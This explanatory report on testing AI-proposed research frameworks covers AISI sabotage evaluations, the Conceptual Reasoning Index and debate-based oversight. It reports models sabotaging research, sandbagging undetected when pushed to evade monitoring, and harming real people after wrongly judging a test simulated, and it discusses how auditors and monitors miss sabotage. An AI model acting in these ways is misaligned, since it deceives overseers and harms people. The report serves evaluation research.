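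By late November 2026, UK AISI had not listed a third round of these tests on its blog, and its later posts on models' misbehaviour were mostly about cyber evaluations. Future rounds will also depend on access to models, and in September eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from the Institute.

### How much a clean result shows

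A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, so the Institute measured how realistic its simulation was. It ran ordinary programming tasks through the simulation and asked three Claude models to distinguish the results from records of real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognize because the tasks were unusually sensitive. In the second round, all four models could reliably distinguish these scenarios from real use when asked.

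Models were less likely to mention that they might be in a test when nobody asked. In the first round, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Many of these remarks were made in passing, and the model often went on to treat the situation as real. The Institute could not see GPT-5's full reasoning, so it knows less about whether that model suspected a test.

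Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret in that case, since the model may be behaving well because it thinks it is being watched.

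The number of scenarios also limits what the Institute can conclude. If a model faced each of the 297 scenarios once and the results were independent, finding no sabotage would still be compatible with a true sabotage rate of about 1%. A model that sabotaged one task in a thousand would pass all 297 about 74% of the time. Over ten thousand tasks, that model would sabotage about ten, and a single successful misleading framework would be enough to mislead a field.

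The tests are still useful evidence about the models' dispositions. Many safety researchers had feared that a model would sabotage research as soon as it had an opportunity and a reason, and these models had both in hundreds of scenarios. Other methods can detect a crude saboteur. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic openly, and a person working with an automated auditor identified all three without accusing either of two harmless models. They conclude that Anthropic's checks before release would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

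Concealed sabotage is harder to rule out. When OpenAI pushed its GPT-6 Astra model to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes OpenAI as saying of covert underperformance that "we would likely be unable to catch it". One OpenAI researcher said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked, but that is only a suspicion. The same article reports extensive test results suggesting that Astra is better aligned than its predecessors. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing incidents in cyber evaluations.

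### Sabotage tests take the question as given

A larger problem for judging frameworks is that every scenario in the first round came with its research goal and method already chosen. A model asked to reduce unjustified reports to the authorities could do the work well, do it badly or refuse. The grader had notes on what good work would look like, which assumed that the goal made sense. If a company was wrong about which reports are unjustified, a model that faithfully applied the company's view would get full marks.

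The same limit applies to people who review research for sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November 2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues found that human auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged studies from honest ones. The auditors did not judge the choice of research question.

Adding more scenarios of the same kind would not solve this. A grader would need to know that a better framework existed, and that the model had reason to think so, before marking a framework as sabotage. In an unsettled field, graders may not know this. The test involving sabotage already under way has a similar gap, because its records contain signs of intent that a model could notice and report. A model that inherits a misleading framework from published papers may find no such signs.

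A clean result on sabotage evaluations is stronger evidence against deliberate misleading if models that would mislead a field would also sabotage ordinary tasks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would push a misleading framework on purpose. If the tests would expose 60% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4%. But the tests might expose only 10% of them, because a model patient enough to plan over years might not risk discovery by sabotaging a batch of training data. In that case, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth.

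A clean result doesn't show whether a model is sycophantic or honestly mistaken. A sycophantic model would do very well in the Institute's scenarios because it would accept the goal and carry out the task as asked. A model that was honestly mistaken about which concepts matter would also pass.

### What a test of framework proposals would need

A test aimed at frameworks would have to start before anyone had chosen the question. The examiners would need past problems whose answers they knew but the model and the judges did not. They could use research that is finished but not yet public, as Kirgis and colleagues did to test whole projects. They could also use a model trained only on text from before a problem was resolved, with judges from outside the field who don't know the outcome.

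The model would propose several frameworks for each problem, and the judges would decide which to pursue. The examiners would then assess whether that choice led towards the known resolution or away from it. Unlike backtesting, this test would score the judges' choices as well as the merit of the frameworks.

Comparing three versions of the test would help separate the possible causes. In the first, the request would be neutral. The second would reveal which theory the user favours, and any increase in bad choices would measure sycophancy. In the third, confined to a closed experiment, the examiners would tell the model to recommend whatever it expected to fail. If the judges chose no worse than with an honest model, the tested model would lack either the foresight or the persuasiveness to mislead them. This would not show whether any model has a motive to mislead, so the examiners would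 still need tests like the Institute's.

Such a test would be hard to run. Famous cases such as caloric and the aether are no use with current models, because their training data includes how those cases were resolved. It would also be hard to find enough other cases. If judges chose a bad framework 20% of the time with an honest model and 40% with a dishonest one, the examiners would need about 80 independent problems for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same problems for both models would reduce the total, but few fields have even a dozen suitable cases. Resolved problems may also be easier than open ones, so judges who did well in the test might do worse on open problems in alignment.

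## How can a framework be tested before the field has ground truth?

Alignment has few solved problems to test a framework on, but researchers have to choose frameworks now. They can check narrower things, such as whether the arguments for a framework are good or whether its theorems follow from its definitions, but every such check misses some kinds of fault.

### Judging arguments when nobody knows the answer

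Nobody has settled whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but its supporters and opponents largely agree on which objections are serious. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, used this kind of agreement to test language models. Their questions are conceptual in much the same sense as Carlsmith's conceptual research. One example is whether a formal definition captures the informal idea behind it, which is the question a new framework usually raises.

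The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset contains short texts that defend a position, each paired with counterarguments. Experts rate each counterargument from 0 to 1 on seven scales. The most important are centrality (how much of the position depends on the point under attack), strength (how far the attack succeeds), correctness, and an overall score.

One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One counterargument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this counterargument overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it a "focused, devastating critique". A better counterargument is about the second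 premise. Saying that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true includes saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave this counterargument 0.95, 1 and 1.

To measure how well experts agree, four people independently rated the same 52 counterarguments, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours and were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument itself. By the end, all but three of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less. In one case, the raters agreed on the strength of a counterargument even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true.

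On a combined error scale, the experts' first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. Ratings from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. The experts' first ratings are the fairer measure of agreement, because a long discussion can lead people to agree whether or not they are right.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

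By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 counterarguments and 2,140 expert ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two smaller benchmarks to give each model a single score, with random guessing scoring 0.

| Benchmark | What a model does | Items used | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments, which researchers compare with experts' ratings | 1,461 counterarguments | 60% | 85 |
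| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences, which researchers check for consistency | 567 constraints | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions in decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

The LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its ceiling is 85 because the experts' own ratings are noisy. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

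ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, one copy of a model might give a 20% chance that current AI systems are conscious, while another gives a 25% chance that they are conscious and can suffer. These answers can't both be right, because two claims are never more likely to be true together than either is alone. Language models generated almost 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked by hand.

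The questions in DTBench are about decisions linked to predictions of what the decider will do, or to the choices of its near copies. In the best-known case, Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box.

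On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will stop separating the best models around mid-2027. DTBench has nearly reached that point, as Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly.

The index measures a model's reasoning skill, so it can help identify models likely to make honest mistakes. A model that cannot tell the two objections to Aunt Dahlia's argument apart should not review frameworks. The index reveals little about sycophancy, because a model rating a stranger's argument has no user to agree with. It does not detect sabotage, since a model could reason very well and use that skill to mislead.

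### When the experts share a mistake

Agreement with experts is a good sign only if the experts are right, and a whole field may be wrong in the same way. Suppose 50% of the variation in experts' ratings comes from true differences in quality, 35% from a bias that all the experts share, and 15% from each expert's own error, with all of these independent. Any two experts' ratings then correlate at 0.85, but each expert's ratings correlate with true quality at only √0.5, or 0.71. If there were no shared bias and true quality accounted for 85% of the variation, each expert's ratings would correlate with true quality at 0.92, but any two experts' ratings would still correlate at 0.85, so the correlation between experts can't distinguish the two cases.

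A British physicist in 1880 would probably have given a high rating to the objection that Kelvin's vortex rings might be unstable, and a low one to the objection that the fluid might not exist. A model trained to match such ratings would have learned to find flaws in the vortex atom theory while accepting its central assumption. This would have been useful, since instability was one of the reasons Kelvin gave up the theory, but it would not have led anyone to look for a different kind of atom.

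LMCA offers some protection because its experts judge arguments separately from conclusions. Two people who disagree about consciousness can both see that an argument is circular. The protection fails when all the raters share a premise that none of them thinks to question. Cooper and colleagues (2025) report that differences of interpretation caused far more disagreement than the raters' own views did, but they allow that other raters might have produced different results. The dataset also depends heavily on Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 counterarguments, so at most 695 of the 2,140 ratings came from anyone else. Ratings from researchers of rival schools would be more informative than more ratings from the same circle.

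The other two benchmarks have a similar limit. A believer in caloric could have given perfectly consistent probabilities. DTBench includes 130 further questions about attitudes, such as whether a model would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Epoch AI notes that these have no objectively correct answers and do not count towards the score. Leaving them out of the score is sensible, but it means a model can get almost every scored question right without showing that it can choose well between decision theories, which is the kind of choice a field makes when it adopts a framework.

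### A judge trained on expert ratings

An expert takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short text, and a company might want to screen thousands of arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train a model to produce the ratings instead. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on a few hundred expert-rated counterarguments from LMCA to predict each rating as a single digit. They measured how often the model put two arguments in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the difference between the experts' ratings. For example, reversing two arguments that experts rated 0.9 and 0.2 counts as 0.7.

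The researchers repeated the training on five different splits of the data and tested each version on arguments it had not seen. On average, training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the gain came from recognizing bad arguments. In one test set, experts had rated 58 arguments written by language models at 0.1 or less. Before training, Qwen scored 29% of these at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of equally bad arguments written by people. After training, it scored none of them that high.

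The untrained model may have overrated fluent, confident writing, which is the error a judge of AI-written frameworks most needs to avoid. Another explanation is that Cooper and colleagues deliberately included some model-written arguments that AI judges tended to overrate. The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the arguments, so it had not merely memorized phrases. It could still have relied on clues that survive rewording, such as the order of an argument's points.

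The researchers next want to train models to write arguments that the judge rates highly. They expect the models to find ways to exploit the judge, and Bowkis and colleagues' argument about optimization pressure supports that expectation. Such a judge may therefore be safer to use for screening proposals from models that have never trained against it.

A trained judge could catch honest errors and flattering arguments if the experts whose ratings it was trained on would have caught them. It might also expose a clumsy saboteur. It is unlikely to detect that an argument leaves out a better alternative, because it rates only what the argument includes.

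### Debate and decomposition

Debate is a way for people to judge arguments too long or difficult for them to check in full. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI model defends a claim and another attacks it. When the defender supports the claim with two smaller claims, the attacker picks the one that seems weaker, and the defender has to support that one in turn. Ten rounds can narrow an argument of 1,024 steps to a single step, and the human judge only has to rule on that step. If the argument contains a false step and the attacker can find it, the defender should lose.

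Other methods of scalable oversight also divide a hard task into smaller ones. People or AI systems judge the parts, and a fixed procedure combines their answers. Experiments support debate on questions with known answers. In one by Akbir Khan and others, which Cooper and colleagues cite, debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Such results are weaker evidence that debate works on conceptual questions, where researchers cannot check which side was right. Cooper and colleagues also warn of obfuscated arguments, which are so long and tangled that an opponent may be sure they contain a mistake but unable to find it.

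Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, raise two objections to using these methods for safety assessments. The first is that some of the smaller tasks still require difficult judgements. For example, researchers who deliberately train a model to scheme and then study it may want to know how much they can infer about a company's next system. Dividing that question further will not make it a matter of fact. Existing methods assume that a single person can answer each small question clearly and correctly, but here experts may disagree. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

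A debate about a framework could run into this problem quickly. If one model proposes that deception in AI systems works like a phase change and another attacks the proposal, they may soon agree about the equations and the data but still disagree about whether the equations measure what people mean by deception. The judge then has to answer that original question, though the debate has removed the material that obscured it.

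The second objection is about how to recombine the answers. Debate was designed for deductive arguments, in which the conclusion holds if every step does. In a safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and the answers depend on one another. Suppose a conclusion requires ten claims to be true, and judges correctly give each a 95% chance. If the claims are independent, the conclusion has a 60% chance of being true. If the claims are either all true or all false, it has a 95% chance, and if at most one can be false, it has a 50% chance. The judges could therefore be right about every claim and still not know how likely the conclusion is.

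Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, and its accuracy would show how much information had survived. People would have less to read and fewer connections to trace. But if all the original studies shared a mistaken framework, the condensed version would score well by preserving the mistake.

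In principle, debate could expose all three kinds of misleading proposal, because the attacker gains by finding any fault, whatever its cause. But two copies of one model may have the same blind spots, and two models trained to win over the same judge may both appeal to the judge's prejudices. An opponent that shared a saboteur's aims would also be less likely to expose it. To measure how much goes undetected, Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to catch them with AI help.

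### What a proof checker certifies

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step against fixed rules. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

A proof checker does not accept a step on authority, so it would have rejected the AI-written proofs that relied on a supposedly fundamental result without proving it. It rejects a gap whether the cause is carelessness, a wish to please or an attempt to deceive. Proof checking is therefore the strongest safeguard available for the deduction itself. Readers can then concentrate on the definitions and the final statement, which may fill one page when the proof fills a hundred.

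They still have to read that page, because a program can prove a theorem from bad definitions as easily as from good ones. Suppose an AI system defines an agent as controllable if some instruction would make it stop, then proves that every agent of a certain kind is controllable, and a checker accepts the proof. The definition doesn't require anyone to know the instruction or be able to send it, so an agent that had locked its operators out could still qualify. A busy reader might miss this flaw by treating the definition as a formality.

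Cooper and colleagues use voting to make the same distinction. A checked proof can settle the mathematical question of whether a list of requirements for a voting system is contradictory, but no proof will settle the conceptual question of which requirements the system should meet. Similarly, the logicians of 1936 could prove their definitions of computability equivalent but could not prove that any of them matched the informal idea of a method.

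Most mathematicians work with definitions that their field agreed on long ago. OpenAI's release included a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose definition nobody disputes, so a checked proof would leave readers with few doubts about it. A formal theory of deception or safety would start from new definitions, and checking its proofs would leave most of the important questions open. Hsu's paper is a useful comparison because its critics accepted GPT-5's equation but disputed what it showed.

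### Five checks on a small proposal

Researchers can also protect themselves by changing how they use a model. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* is a 2025 guide by the pseudonymous blogger eggsyntax for people who believe they have made a discovery with an AI's help. Its warning signs include long conversations, a model with its memory switched on, and a lot of new terminology. The guide is mainly for people who have not published in the field, but professional researchers may have the same experience.

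In an invented example, a team wants to know how long an AI agent can work before a person has to review its work. A model suggests measuring "supervision debt", and the team likes the idea. Each action adds between 0 (easy to undo) and 1 (impossible to undo) to the debt. When the debt reaches 5, the agent has to stop for a review, which resets the debt to 0. Twenty small edits at 0.1 each and three emails at 1 each would add up to 5.

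The first check is to present the idea as someone else's. A team member might write, "A colleague sent me this proposal. What are its main weaknesses?" The guide recommends against presenting an idea as one's own because models tend to validate ideas presented that way, and the experiments by Dubois and colleagues on "I believe" and "the user believes" give this some support. This check works only against sycophancy, and it may produce criticism for its own sake if the model infers that the user wants criticism.

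The second check is to ask a fresh model with no memory of earlier conversations. The guide suggests deciding how much weight to give the answer before reading it, and warns against taking the criticism back to the first model, which may argue the user out of it. These precautions prevent a long conversation from influencing the verdict, but the guide reports no test of them. A fresh model can also miss the same faults as the first. Oppenheim found that several models missed the fault in Hsu's test until he pointed to it. In the example, a fresh model might object that an email to a customer is riskier than an email to a colleague. That is a fair criticism of the scores, but the team could correct them without questioning the idea of a debt.

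A rival framework is more likely to raise that question. For the third check, the team describes its problem to people and models with different backgrounds, without showing them the proposal. A financial auditor might begin with detection risk, the chance that an audit fails to find a serious error. Supervision debt leaves this risk out. It treats every review as a complete success, so an agent that can hide its mistakes will have its debt cancelled at each review. This check could expose an honest error, and could also expose sabotage if the sources are truly independent. The argument for independence is strong, but the studies of AI-written ideas have not tested whether researchers who collect rival frameworks choose better ones.

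Fourth, the team states in advance what would count against the proposal. It might run 200 practice tasks in a sealed environment, record how much damage the agent does in each, and commit to dropping supervision debt if it predicts the damage no better than a count of the agent's actions. Putting this commitment in writing makes it harder to rescue the idea afterwards by adjusting the scores. Jansen and colleagues used a similar rule in their backtest, but they did not test whether it improves researchers' decisions.

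One reader of the guide objected that good science doesn't always start with a testable hypothesis. Researchers also build instruments, explore data, and find simpler theories that make the same predictions as older ones. The author largely agreed, but feared that anyone fooled by a model would claim to be an exception. Frameworks are often among the exceptions the reader had in mind, because they may be valuable for the questions they suggest. A team could still say in advance which questions a framework should help answer within six months.

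The practice tasks could also fail to reveal the fault that the auditor noticed, because supervision debt might predict damage very well if the tasks contain no reviews, or only reviews that work. So the fifth check is to try the framework on cases whose outcome is known. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm some $440 million. The framework passes this test, since trades are hard to undo and the debt would have reached 5 almost at once. In February 1995, Barings Bank collapsed after its trader Nick Leeson lost £827 million and hid the losses in a special account. The bank's auditors had visited his office the previous summer without finding them. The framework fails here because that visit would have reset the debt to zero while the losses grew.

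This check has the clearest success of the five, since physicists used Weinberg's theory in the same way to show what Hsu's test could not detect. But one success in physics does not establish how well the check works in general. Testing a framework on a known case can expose a bad one whether the cause is flattery, error or sabotage, but passing the test proves much less. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues point out in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) that Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham described refraction successfully with the wrong ideas about vision. Similarly, a team that had tested supervision debt only on the Knight Capital case would have kept it.

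### Should researchers make AI less prone to slop?

These checks would matter less if AI systems stopped producing convincing nonsense. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, has argued that safety researchers should help achieve this, even though it would make AI systems more capable. He accepts Wentworth's claim that slop is a more likely path to disaster than scheming. In his own research, he found that models asked for a new proof tended to assume what they were supposed to prove, and that the flaw took him longer to find as the models improved.

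Demski lists several properties that would help. A model should apply what it knows in one context wherever else it is relevant, follow reasons to a conclusion instead of finding reasons for one it has already chosen, and recognize the limits of its knowledge. He thinks logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, might suggest how to build such models.

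He illustrates the choice with two imagined futures. In the first, safety researchers discover how to make a model apply its knowledge consistently but keep the method secret to avoid speeding up AI. Two years later, a more capable model proposes safety measures that are extremely convincing but inadequate. These become the field's dominant approach, and better ideas are overlooked. In the second, the researchers publish the method, AI advances faster, and the later model assesses its own proposals realistically.

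One critic replied that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work very well. In this view, today's systems mainly lack the ability to form correct and coherent ideas about complicated subjects, and a system with that ability would be close to a dangerous superintelligence. Making AI less prone to slop would then speed up the arrival of that danger as much as it helped safety research. The critic added that companies will develop the ability anyway, so safety researchers gain nothing by hurrying them.

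Another reader tried to put Demski's case in these terms, imagining three days' progress on abilities useful for safety for each day's progress on dangerous ones, while the critic expected one for one. Demski thought it too simple to put safety and capabilities on a single scale. He argued that it matters how an AI's performance declines outside the range people can test. A system that performs superbly within that range and fails suddenly just beyond it is especially dangerous, because its users will assume that it is still competent. A gradual decline gives them more warning. He acknowledged that the whole argument was conjectural and depended partly on companies being willing to listen when their AI says it does not know.

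The evidence on conceptual reasoning partly supports both the critic and Demski. In the 2025 tests on LMCA, generally more capable models were usually better judges of arguments, as the critic would expect. On the later index, however, Claude Fable 5 scored below Claude Opus 5 despite doing better on many other benchmarks, so general ability and skill at judging arguments do not always improve together. The trained judge is stronger evidence for Demski, because training on a few hundred expert ratings made a small model much less likely to rate bad arguments highly. The researchers did not report whether the same training improved any dangerous skill. Measuring both effects could test the critic's guess of one for one.
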